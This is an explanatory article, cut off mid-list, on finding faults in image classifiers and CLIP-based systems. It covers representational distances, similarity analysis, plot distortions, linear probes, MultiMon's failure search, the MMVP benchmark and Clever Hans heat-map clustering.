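# Finding faults in classifiers from unrelated concepts that lie close together in their representations

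## How distances inside a classifier are measured and compared with meaning

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "lizard", "dog" or "fern". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which turn each picture into a long list of numbers before choosing a label. When two pictures produce nearly the same list, the later stages of the network have little information to distinguish them, so the distances between lists give some idea of which pictures the network processes similarly. These distances usually match what a person would expect, with spaniels near terriers, but *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports a network that placed lizards close to some plants and fruits.

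Some researchers look for faults in a classifier by collecting unexpected clusters, which are groups of inputs or classes that lie close together in its representations although people would call them unrelated. They hope that such a cluster points to something wrong in the training data, the training objective or the network's architecture. Others doubt that closeness means much. Both groups rely on the same few measurements, and the result can depend heavily on how the researcher takes them.

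### Layers, representations and the final classifier

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer put out, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on the results. Each output number is the activation of one unit. All the activations that a picture produces at a layer form its representation there, a vector that often has a thousand or more entries. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe the same idea for brains, with each neuron as one dimension of a space, each object as a point in it, and the arrangement of the points as the representational geometry. They add that later stages can easily group items that lie in one cluster and ignore the differences between them. This is useful if the items are two photographs of dogs, but may be harmful if they are a lizard and a fern.

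The last layer of an ordinary classifier is much simpler than the stack below it. For a representation h it computes

softmax(Wh + b)

where W holds one row of weights per class, b holds one constant per class, and softmax rescales the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. This is a linear classifier: it can only divide the space with flat boundaries. As Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, put it, the task of the whole network is to arrive at a final representation that such a simple device can use. The usual training loss looks only at the probability on the correct label. A lizard picture that gets 5% for "fern" costs exactly as much as one that gets 5% for "dog", so nothing in the loss directly asks for lizards to lie nearer to dogs than to ferns.

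Other models learn their representations without a fixed list of labels, and two of them are used often in this field. The first is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) and trained on 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet. CLIP has an image network and a text network whose outputs lie in one shared space. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and moves the outputs for the N true pairs closer together and those for the N² − N false pairings further apart. With CLIP's batch size of 32,768, that makes about a billion false pairings per step. To classify a picture, CLIP passes the class names through the text network and picks the name whose output is closest to the picture's.

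DINOv2, from Meta, uses neither labels nor captions. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained it on 142 million images with two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student. The two copies receive different crops of the same picture, and training moves the student's output towards the teacher's. The student also has to match the teacher on patches of the picture that are hidden from the student. A further term in the loss pushes each vector in a batch away from its nearest neighbour, which changes the distances that the diagnosis uses. One reason Oquab and colleagues give for avoiding captions is that a caption only approximates what is in an image, so details it leaves out may never reach the representation.

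*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes newer models of both kinds. SigLIP 2 adds captioning, self-distillation and masked prediction to image-text matching. DINOv3 keeps the student-teacher scheme and adds a step to stabilise the fine-grained features. The two families are therefore less distinct than they were.

### From a layer to a list of suspicious pairs

The diagnosis starts with choosing a layer. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) uses the penultimate layer, the one just before the final classifier, because it is closest to the network's behaviour and matched human similarity judgments best. The second reason is a slight drawback when looking for faults, because that layer is likely to have the fewest disagreements with people. In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022),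 the choice depends on the type of model. The paper uses the shared space for image-text models and the vector that enters the projection head (extra layers used only in training) for self-supervised models. For classifiers, it uses either the penultimate layer or the final scores, whichever agrees better with people.

A researcher can compare the vectors of single pictures, or average the vectors in each class and compare the class means. Averaging keeps the number of comparisons manageable. The standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes and so 499,500 pairs of class means, whereas 50,000 separate pictures make about 1.25 billion pairs. But averaging can hide a split within a class. If half the lizard photographs lie among the animals and half among the plants, the mean lies somewhere between and may be far from both halves.

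Then the researcher needs a measure of closeness. The commonest is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at a right angle. The main alternative is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance ‖x − y‖.

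An invented example with three coordinates shows how this works. Let the coordinates be green texture, leafy background and animacy (how strongly the picture registers as a living animal), and let the network produce

- lizard = (3, 2, 1)
- dog = (0, 1, 2)
- fern = (3, 3, 0)

For lizard and fern, the products add up to 9 + 6 + 0 = 15 and the lengths are √14 and √18, which gives a cosine of about 0.94. For lizard and dog, the products add up to 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 and the lengths are √14 and √5, which gives about 0.48. The lizard is closer to the fern than to the dog, even though its animacy coordinate marks it as an animal, because the two coordinates for greenery outweigh the one for animacy.

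Euclidean distance gives the same result here, but it does not always. Suppose a second photograph of the fern, taken in poor light, produces activations a third as strong, (1, 1, 0). Its cosines with the lizard and the dog are unchanged, but by Euclidean distance it is now slightly closer to the dog (2.24) than to the lizard (2.45). Correlation, a third measure, first subtracts each vector's average from its values. The lizard becomes (1, 0, −1) and the dog (−1, 0, 1), so two vectors with a cosine of 0.48 have a correlation of −1, the lowest possible value. *THINGSvision*, a software toolbox for extracting activations, lets users choose among all three measures. An unexpected cluster that appears under one measure but not another is weak evidence of a fault in the classifier.

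After choosing a measure, the researcher fills in a similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column per item. The simplest way to read it is to list each item's nearest neighbours. The researcher can also run a clustering algorithm on the vectors, usually k-means, which places k centres, assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. *ChannelExplorer* (2025), which describes a tool for inspecting the layers of classifiers, warns that a cluster containing many different classes can mean that the network confuses them, or merely that the algorithm started from badly placed centres.

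### What counts as related

To judge whether the lizard's position is wrong, the researcher needs a reference of relatedness, an outside standard for which concepts belong together. Three such standards are in common use.

WordNet is a hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its labels. Muttenthaler and colleagues use it to extract basic categories, such as dog, and superordinate categories, such as animal. WordNet takes little effort to use and covers every ImageNet class, but whether two classes count as unrelated depends on the level of the hierarchy used. A lizard and a fern are unrelated if the categories are "animal" and "plant", but one level higher both are in "organism", so the pair would not be flagged.

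Human judgments are more direct. In the odd-one-out task, a person looks at three pictures and picks the one that fits least, which reveals the pair they find most alike. The largest collection for everyday objects is THINGS, for which *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) reports 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people on 1,854 objects. Even so, the responses cover less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triplets, or about eight judgments per pair of objects if the triplets are spread evenly. Each object also has only one photograph, so judgments about "lizard" are based on a single lizard picture.

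Triplets have no right answer, as *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) points out, and different people may choose differently. Because of this disagreement, Muttenthaler and colleagues put the highest accuracy a model can reach on THINGS at 66.67%, compared with 33% for guessing.

*Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes how to run the same test on a model by computing the three cosines in a triplet, finding the highest, and counting the remaining picture as the model's odd one out. In the invented example, the lizard and the fern have the highest cosine, so the model's odd one out is the dog, although most people would presumably choose the fern.

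The third kind of reference is another model, which can rate any number of pictures that no person has compared. Muttenthaler and colleagues took an image-text model, adjusted its space with a linear transformation plus a shift so that it reproduced the THINGS choices as well as possible, and used the result as a stand-in for people on ImageNet. The adjusted model reached 61.7% on THINGS, not far below the ceiling. However, a disagreement between the two models may reflect a fault in the second model rather than in the classifier, and comparing them won't reveal a fault they share.

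### Comparing the two tables

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a model with a reference by correlating their similarity matrices. It comes from neuroscience, where nobody can say which neuron in a brain corresponds to which unit of a network. RSA avoids the need for such a match by showing the same pictures to both and comparing the distances between pictures in each.

Each table is symmetric, so the half above the diagonal, the upper triangle, contains every pair once. For n items that is m = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The RSA score is usually Spearman's rank correlation between the two triangles. One ranks the pairs from most to least similar in each table, takes the difference d between the two ranks of each pair, and computes (if there are no ties)

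ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

A score of 1 means that the two tables put the pairs in the same order. Kriegeskorte and Kievit recommend ranks where there is no reason to expect the two sets of distances to rise and fall in a straight line with each other, and there seldom is one when the first set consists of cosines and the second of human choices. Here is the example again, with invented human similarities:

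| Pair | Cosine in model | Human similarity | Rank in model | Rank for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lizard–fern | 0.94 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| lizard–dog | 0.48 | 0.7 | 2 | 1 |
| dog–fern | 0.32 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. That looks like moderate agreement, even though the model gets the only interesting question wrong. It is also far from statistically significant. The standard test shuffles the item labels and measures how often the shuffled score is at least as high. With three items, half of the six possible orderings score 0.5 or more.

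Individual pairs are more useful for finding faults than the overall score, because one misplaced class among 1,000 affects only 999 of 499,500 pairs, about 0.2%, and would hardly change ρ. The researcher therefore goes back to the two tables and flags the pairs whose ranks differ most, or those that are among the nearest neighbours in the model but belong to different superordinate categories in the reference. With half a million pairs, some mismatches will occur by chance. Kriegeskorte and Kievit consider looking through such tables a good way to discover unexpected structure, but they say that any theoretical conclusion needs a prior hypothesis and a statistical test.

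In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) stress that the procedure leaves many choices to the researcher, including the distance measure and the type of correlation. They object more fundamentally that two systems can receive a high similarity score while relying on quite different features.

### What two-dimensional pictures keep and distort

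Many people first see an unexpected cluster in a scatter plot. A flat page can always preserve the distances between three points, but a thousand class means can need up to 999 dimensions, and any method that plots them in two must then distort some of the distances.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the two directions along which the points vary most and drops the rest. Dropping directions can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it, so points are at least as far apart in the full space as they appear in a PCA plot. Points that overlap in the plot may be far apart along a direction it omits, so PCA can show false clusters of the kind that someone looking for faults hopes to find. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts often use PCA to identify clusters, although it suits that task poorly. Multidimensional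 scaling (MDS) instead arranges the points so that their distances match the originals as closely as possible. It treats large and small distances more evenly, and it can make distances either too short or too long.

The two most popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, focus on neighbourhoods. t-SNE turns the distances from each point into probabilities that the other points are its neighbours, using a bell curve whose width it adjusts for each point. It computes similar probabilities for the plot, using a curve that falls off more slowly, and moves the plotted points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. Earlier theoretical work proved that this produces good plots of well-separated data, but a clustered plot does not imply that the data are clustered.

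Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that for any dataset there is another with arbitrarily weak clusters that yields exactly the same t-SNE plots. Adding a constant to every squared distance has this effect, because the constant cancels when t-SNE computes its probabilities. In the lizard example, the squared distances are 2 (lizard–fern), 11 (lizard–dog) and 17 (dog–fern). Adding 1,000 to each makes the three distances differ by less than 1% but doesn't change the t-SNE plots. The order of neighbours also stays the same, so a t-SNE plot may correctly show which point is nearest to another without showing whether the two are close.

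Their other results show that when all points are nearly equidistant, as often happens in high dimensions, tiny changes to the distances can produce completely different plots, and adding a single point can make two clear clusters disappear. Faraway outliers often end up inside a cluster in the plot.

Plots can also hide real closeness. *EmbedOR* (2025) reports that on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, UMAP drew the 1s far from the 4s and the 7s, although EmbedOR's own distance measure marked those digits as quite similar and easily confused. Someone looking for suspicious neighbours in that plot would have missed them. The gaps between clusters are generally the least trustworthy part of such a plot, and *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) also warns against relying on the clusters' relative positions and sizes. For the last convolutional layer of one classifier, however, *ChannelExplorer*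 reports that t-SNE and UMAP preserved the distances between classes, while PCA and MDS reflected local structure and variance more. Checking whether a plot has preserved those distances requires comparing it with the original ones.

So a researcher who sees a cluster in a plot has reason to check it against the full vectors. They can look up the actual nearest neighbours or compute the silhouette score, which Bergam and colleagues use to measure how well separated clusters are. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which ranges from −1 to 1. If the lizard is grouped with the dog, a is 3.32 and b, the distance to the fern, is 1.41, so the lizard's score is −0.57. The score is negative because the lizard is closer to the fern than to the dog.

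### Linear probes

Distances don't show what information the later layers could still extract from a representation. The usual way to find out is with a linear probe. One freezes the network, collects its representations at some layer, and uses them to train a small linear classifier of the same form as the final layer. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model, because a probe never alters the network. One can also train a probe on labels that the network was not trained on, such as "animal or not" or the colour of the background.

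This differs from measuring distance because two concepts can be close in the whole space and still be cleanly separated along one direction. The lizard's nearest neighbour is the fern, but the rule "animacy minus 0.5" gives +0.5 for the lizard, +1.5 for the dog and −0.5 for the fern, so it separates the animals from the plant without error.

Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes from layers throughout ResNet-50, an image network. On held-out images, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 94% after the first block of layers, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. A layer can only pass on or lose the information it receives, so the error fell because later layers put that information in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. A claim that the model separates these classes is therefore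 incomplete unless it names the layer.

Probes can also mislead. With enough dimensions and few examples, a linear classifier can fit any grouping of the examples. The three vectors of the example allow a flat boundary for every possible grouping, even one that separates the lizard from the dog and the fern, and only new pictures would show that this probe is useless. Alain and Bengio warn of this overfitting and prefer to score probes on data not used to fit them. They also found that passing images of handwritten digits through the randomly set layers of a small, untrained network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe's success on a trained network may therefore come partly from the input and the architecture, and the obvious comparison is with an untrained copy of the same network.

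## The case for searching for unrelated inputs that a model encodes alike

Some researchers look for a model's faults by starting with pairs of inputs that it encodes almost identically. If the two inputs plainly differ in meaning, any system that uses their vectors will probably treat them alike and so be wrong about at least one. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, call this erroneous agreement. The main attraction is that one can search for it without labels or a list of suspected faults, whereas a linear probe needs labelled examples and a property chosen in advance.

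### Why a shared vector should lead to errors

For the final layer of a classifier, the argument has an exact form. If two inputs have the representations h₁ and h₂, and w_k is the row of weights for class k, their scores for that class differ by w_k · (h₁ − h₂), and

|w_k · (h₁ − h₂)| ≤ ‖w_k‖ ‖h₁ − h₂‖

No choice of weights can give two inputs different labels if their representations are identical, and only large weights can if the representations are merely close. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are √(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32 apart. A row of weights with length 10 could turn that distance into a score difference of 3.2, which would change the odds of a class by a factor of about 24. A close pair is therefore a good place to look for an error but doesn't prove that there is one, and a language model can sometimes separate two pictures whose vectors are this close.

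The argument also assumes that the two inputs should produce different outputs. This is a safe assumption for an image generator, which should draw different pictures for captions with different meanings. But a classifier should give photographs of two different dogs the same label, and its training is meant to bring their representations close together. Tong and colleagues think the method could in principle extend to classifiers and language models. They applied it to systems that turn text into pictures, videos or 3D scenes, where it saves the most time because producing a single output could take over a minute.

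### MultiMon and the captions that CLIP confuses

Tong and colleagues built MultiMon in 2023 to find faults in CLIP's text encoder, which many image generators of the time used to process prompts. MultiMon computes two vectors for each caption in a large collection, one from CLIP and one from DistilRoBERTa, a small text model used to judge how related two captions are. It discards every pair of captions whose DistilRoBERTa vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 and ranks the rest by the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors. The top pairs are captions that CLIP encodes alike but DistilRoBERTa does not, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups".

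The search found 33,922 such pairs among 157,351 sentences from SNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another. It found 2,131,440 among 616,767 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. These are only about 3 and 11 in every million possible pairs, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of captions, so even a modest collection contains many such pairs.

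MultiMon then gives a language model the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP cosine similarity, as many as fit in the prompt, and prompts it to list the general types of failure they share. Tong and colleagues ran this step three times with each of three language models. GPT-4 found 14 patterns, Claude v1.3 found 11 and GPT-3.5 found 8. Without the pairs, GPT-4 produced only two of its 14 patterns, homonyms and "subtle differences", and its descriptions were of little use for producing new failures.

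In the last step, GPT-4 wrote 82 new caption pairs for each pattern. Tong and colleagues counted a pair as a success if the cosine similarity between its two CLIP embeddings was above 0.88. The table gives the results for eight of GPT-4's patterns.

| What differs | Example of a generated pair | Successful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rough quantity | a bowl with many apples / with few apples | 98.7% |
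| Time | a child opening a birthday present / about to open one | 96.2% |
| Who does what to whom | a lion hunting a gazelle / a gazelle hunting a lion | 91.5% |
| Presence | a sky with clouds / without clouds | 91.5% |
| Position | a cat on top of a car / underneath a car | 89.6% |
| Exact number | two children playing soccer / four children | 72.0% |
| Intensity | a light rain on the street / a heavy downpour | 62.5% |
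| Action or state | a car driving down the road / parked beside it | 41.5% |

The success rate was 100% for negation, 35.3% for attributes such as colour and size, and only 1.2% for homonyms, with an average of about 71% over all 14 patterns. GPT-4 had also named homonyms without seeing any pairs, so that pattern may have come from its general knowledge of what is hard for text models rather than from the data. A success here only means that two vectors are close. For the "near synonyms" pattern, which had a success rate of 65.9%, this is arguably what a good text model should produce.

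Tong and colleagues tested whether close vectors lead to wrong pictures by comparing 100 of MultiMon's pairs with 100 from a baseline that started with random MS-COCO pairs but otherwise followed the same steps. For each pair, they generated images with one of four generators (three versions of Stable Diffusion, and Midjourney 5.1). Two of the researchers, who didn't know which method had produced a pair, looked at each image next to both captions and chose the one that matched, or neither. A pair counted as a failure if they chose the wrong caption or neither for at least one image. 80% of MultiMon's pairs failed, compared with 20.5% of the baseline's. The failure rate rose fairly steadily with the CLIP cosine and jumped to 65% at 0.88, so they used that value as the cutoff.

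This is much better evidence than the cosines alone. However, some of the failures are not real, because the annotators judged that about 9% of MultiMon's caption pairs describe the same image, as "a nice house" and "a lovely house" do. The comparison also doesn't show whether CLIP caused the errors. A typical baseline pair was a woman painting a landscape and a landscape painting on a wall, which involved no negation or counting. Image generators might draw clouds in a sky "without clouds" whichever text model encodes the prompt.

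A follow-up test by Tong and colleagues gives some support to that suspicion. They took 27 inputs that had produced failures in CLIP-based systems and gave them to two image generators that don't rely on CLIP in the same way. DeepFloyd, which encodes prompts with the text model T5, failed on 70.8% of them, and DALL-E 3, which uses a proprietary text model, failed on 69.3%. These are not failure rates for ordinary captions, because the inputs came from the figures of an early version of the paper. Tong and colleagues suggest that the training data of different text models may have the same gaps, in which case the close CLIP vectors are a symptom of a wider problem.

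Tong and colleagues also repeated every step with T5 in place of CLIP. This search found eight patterns, with an average success rate of 77.3%. Two of them, ambiguous pronouns and times of day such as sunrise and midnight, did not appear in the search with CLIP. In the examples they show, captions with these two patterns led to wrong pictures from the T5-based generator but not from a CLIP-based one. This is more specific evidence for the method, because the errors depended on which encoder the generator used.

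A fault in a shared encoder is also hard to repair. Many products used CLIP's text network in 2023, so one caption pair could make all of them fail. Tong and colleagues point out that improving CLIP's vectors would not be enough. The developers of most of these products would also have to retrain their own models on the new vectors.

The paired captions in the table share nearly all their words and differ in one respect that matters, so they are hardly unrelated in the way that a lizard and a fern are. This follows from how MultiMon selects pairs, because the captions with the highest CLIP cosines in a large collection are almost the same. MultiMon is therefore good at finding distinctions that a model has lost, but it offers only indirect support for the idea that encoding two unrelated concepts alike also indicates a fault.

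### CLIP-blind pairs and the MMVP test

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applied the same idea to pictures, in a study of multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. In most open models of the time, CLIP's image network encoded the picture, a small adapter converted the encoding into input for a language model, and the language model wrote the answer. If CLIP's image network left out a detail, the adapter and language model could not recover it from the encoding.

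The researchers searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of images from the web, for pairs of pictures with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. The paper calls these CLIP-blind pairs. DINOv2 served as the reference because its training uses no language and tends to preserve more visual detail. The researchers then inspected such pairs by eye, identified the visible details CLIP had missed, and wrote simple two-choice questions about them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting test, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs of pictures and 300 questions.

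A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so guessing gives 25%. A model that receives the same information about both pictures will tend to give the same answer twice. If the correct answers differ, it gets one right and one wrong, so it gets no credit. It can do much worse than guessing, and several models did. LLaVA, an open model built on CLIP, got 5.5% of the pairs right. Its successor, LLaVA-1.5, got 24.7%. Only two models beat guessing, Google's Gemini with 40.7% and OpenAI's GPT-4V with 38.7%.

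Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly on average. Even if each of their mistakes fell in a different pair, they would have got 91.4% of the pairs right, more than 50 points above GPT-4V. Swapping the two answer options, or numbering them instead of lettering them, changed GPT-4V's score by less than two points. The paper concludes that the problem was vision, not language. The experiment rules out a simple preference for one option, but the language model could still misuse good visual information in other ways.

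GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine patterns:

- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition
- quantity and count
- position and relations
- colour and appearance
- structure and physical characteristics
- text
- viewpoint and perspective

The researchers next tested whether bigger versions of CLIP would solve the problem. For each pattern they assembled 15 pairs of pictures with short descriptions, and a model had to match both descriptions in a pair to the right pictures. OpenAI's original CLIP averaged 19.3%, and the best of the newer models, which had more parameters or better training data, averaged 39.3%. The largest, with five billion parameters, reached 33.3%. According to the paper, scale helped only with colour and state, and left seven of the nine patterns unsolved. That may slightly understate the improvement on viewpoint, where two of the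 newer models reached 53.3%, against 13.3% for the original CLIP. On orientation, no model exceeded 26.7%. These figures are all imprecise, because with only 15 pairs per pattern, one pair changes a model's score on that pattern by 6.7 points.

The paper then compared CLIP's score on each pattern with the scores of the multimodal models. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, which both use the same kind of image network as CLIP. The paper takes this as a sign that CLIP's weaknesses pass into the models built on it. But the correlations were about as high for Bard (0.79) and Gemini (0.72), whose image networks were not public. The paper suggests that they may also have relied on something like CLIP. Another possible reason is that some patterns are harder for any model. For GPT-4V the correlation was only 0.31. With nine patterns, a correlation has to exceed about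 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No*, give a reason to doubt that the image network causes all such errors. They too looked for pairs of pictures that CLIP encodes alike, with cosines between 0.96 and 0.99, and wrote yes/no questions about the differences. They also asked each model to describe the same object in its own words. GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4V, answered 60.4% of the yes/no questions correctly but described 84.2% of the pictures correctly. When it got a yes/no question wrong, its description was still right three quarters of the time. In those cases, the information had therefore reached the language model, which failed to use it. When the researchers told GPT-4o to describe the object before answering, its yes/no score rose to 71.3%.

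The 101 pictures were chosen because GPT-4V had failed on them, so they were not a neutral sample. Because the correct answer to every yes/no question was "no", any tendency to answer "yes" would also lower the scores, even without a fault in vision. Still, the correct descriptions show that some questions built from close CLIP vectors catch errors that arise after the encoder.

### Adding DINOv2's features to CLIP's

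If CLIP's image network loses details that DINOv2 keeps, an obvious remedy is to give the language model both. *Eyes Wide Shut?* tried this with LLaVA under the name mixture of features. The simpler version adds the two networks' vectors before the adapter,

v = α v_CLIP + (1 − α) v_DINOv2

where α is CLIP's share. The other version, interleaving, gives each network its own adapter and passes both sets of vectors to the language model in alternation, in the order of the picture regions they come from. The table shows the share of MMVP pairs that each model got right and its score on LLaVA's own benchmark, which measures how well a model follows instructions about pictures.

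| What the language model receives | MMVP | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| Sum, 50% DINOv2 | 12.0 | 78.6 |
| Sum, 75% DINOv2 | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| DINOv2 only | 13.4 | 68.5 |
| Interleaved | 16.7 | 82.8 |

Adding the vectors more than tripled the MMVP score at best but lowered the instruction-following score by six points. DINOv2 alone did worse than the 75% mixture on both measures. Interleaving kept most of the gain without lowering the score on LLaVA's benchmark, but it doubled the number of vectors that the language model has to process, from 256 to 512. The larger number of vectors doesn't explain the gain, because CLIP with larger pictures and 576 vectors scored only 6.0 on MMVP.

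The gain was smaller on LLaVA-1.5, which started from 24.7%. Interleaving raised this to 28.0% (five more pairs out of 150), or to 31.3% (ten more pairs) with larger pictures and 1,152 vectors. The version with larger pictures also did slightly better on a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't there (86.7 against 85.9), but it scored lower on most of the general tests. Its score for reading text in pictures fell from 61.3 to 58.7, and its score on MMBench, a broad test of multimodal models, fell from 67.7 to 65.4.

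MMVP also favors this remedy, because the search for CLIP-blind pairs kept only pictures that DINOv2 separates well. A model with access to DINOv2's vectors should do better on them almost by construction. The paper reports a test with MAE in place of DINOv2. MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures and had no role in choosing the pairs. With MAE, LLaVA-1.5 scored 27.3%, one pair fewer than with DINOv2. This suggests that the gain doesn't come only from the selection, but the rise over CLIP alone was four pairs, which is weak evidence.

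SigLIP 2 learns from both captions and the pictures themselves in a single network, so it gets both kinds of feature without combining two finished networks.

### MMVP scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use MMVP, but they don't all score it the same way. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) follows the original rule that both answers in a pair must be right. *Latent Visual Reasoning* (2025) reports 71.7% for its model LVR, which reconstructs relevant parts of the picture's representation while it reasons. That figure seems to come from scoring each question separately, where guessing gives 50%, so it may not be comparable with GPT-4V's 38.7%, which was scored in pairs.

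*Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) gives two figures for each model, which appear to be the shares of the 300 questions and of the 150 pairs it got right. If so, LVR answers 71.0% of the questions correctly but only 44.7% of the pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, scores 70.3% and 47.3%, and VL-Rethinker, which adds training in visual reasoning, scores 74.3% and 52.0%. Models with about seven billion parameters have therefore overtaken the GPT-4V of 2023, though by far less than comparing the headline figures would suggest. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scores 52.3% and 20.7%, close to what guessing would give. Its low scores may partly reflect the format of its answers or the way the researchers ran the test.

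If Qwen2.5-VL's errors were independent of one another, it would get about 0.703² = 49% of the pairs right, which is close to its actual 47.3%. The original LLaVA got only 5.5%, so far below guessing that it must often have given both pictures in a pair the same answer. Qwen2.5-VL's errors seem to have much less to do with confusing the two pictures, although differences in difficulty between pairs could hide some of that effect.

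These are small models by the standards of 2026. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) tests models as large as Qwen3-VL-235B on MMVP, and that model has about 30 times as many parameters. Wizwand's *vision understanding*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading commercial model, at 86.33%. This second-hand figure would mean that GPT-5 answered 259 of the 300 questions correctly and got at least 72.7% of the pairs right. If the figure is correct, a model released in 2025 had closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4V and people. The 2023 scores are best read as evidence of what CLIP-based systems could not do at the time.

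### Faults that the second model hides

Both searches rely on a second model to decide which inputs differ, so they miss any pair that this model also encodes alike. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that many captions with different meanings have a DistilRoBERTa cosine above 0.7. They chose a low cutoff to remove duplicates, which made MultiMon miss those real faults too. When they sorted the newly generated pairs by DistilRoBERTa cosine, most pairs at every level described visibly different scenes. The score was so poor at separating real differences from rewording that they did not apply it to the new pairs.

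DINOv2 also misses some visual details. It learns to match different crops of a picture, so two photographs that differ mainly in framing may well be close in both DINOv2 and CLIP, and a search based on DINOv2 would then not find the pair. The nine patterns are therefore visual details that CLIP misses and DINOv2 tends to keep, and they don't measure how much both networks miss.

The opposite error is also possible, because the second model may separate inputs for reasons that don't matter. Ranjan, Wen and Bhat (2024), in *Unveiling Glitches*, ran a greater risk of this than the MMVP researchers. For each photograph in Flickr8k, a set of captioned pictures, they listed the ten nearest neighbours in CLIP and in DINOv2 and treated disagreements between the lists as failures of CLIP. They then gave GPT-3.5 the captions of the mismatched pictures and asked it what CLIP was getting wrong. Using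 manual inspection and a further test on altered pictures as well, they reported 14 faults, including confusion between action and stillness and "hallucination of water-like features".

But a disagreement between two lists doesn't show which model is wrong, and GPT-3.5 was given only captions. Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that a vague caption can make two similar pictures look different, and so make CLIP appear to have a fault it doesn't have. For MMVP, people looked at the pictures and wrote the questions themselves, and the volunteers' high score confirms that the differences were real. This took human work on every pair, so MMVP has only 150 pairs, while MultiMon's search of MS-COCO produced more than two million.

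## The case for searching for units and explanations that group wrongly

Searching for inputs that a model encodes alike cannot reveal a fault that leaves the labels correct. Suppose many horse photographs in a collection carry a line of text naming their source. A classifier can learn to rely on this text and still label those photographs correctly. Their representations lie close together, as they should, and test accuracy is high because the test photographs come from the same collection. To find such faults, some researchers compare the reasons for a classifier's decisions, or the units that compute them, and look for groups unrelated to the task.

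This happened with PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 pictures, in which about a fifth of the horse pictures have a source tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe a classifier that relied mainly on the tag. It used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising a picture's local details. Removing the tag greatly lowered its "horse" score, and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained on the same pictures relied on the horse and rider, and its output barely changed without the tag. Both classifiers had high test accuracy, so accuracy did not reveal this difference.

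Lapuschkin and colleagues call a model that relies on such a cue a Clever Hans predictor, after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

### Clustering heat maps within a class

To see what a classifier relied on, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which produces a heat map over the pixels. It starts with the score of the chosen class and works backwards through the layers, dividing the relevance of each unit among its inputs. In its simplest form, a unit k with relevance R_k passes to input j the amount

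R_(j←k) = R_k × a_j w_jk / Σ_i a_i w_ik

where a_j is the input's activation and w_jk is the weight that connects it to the unit. If two inputs contribute 2 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 6, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the values of all the pixels add up to the class score.

Reading thousands of heat maps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups them automatically. For one class at a time, it works as follows:

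1. Compute a heat map for every picture in the class.
2. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
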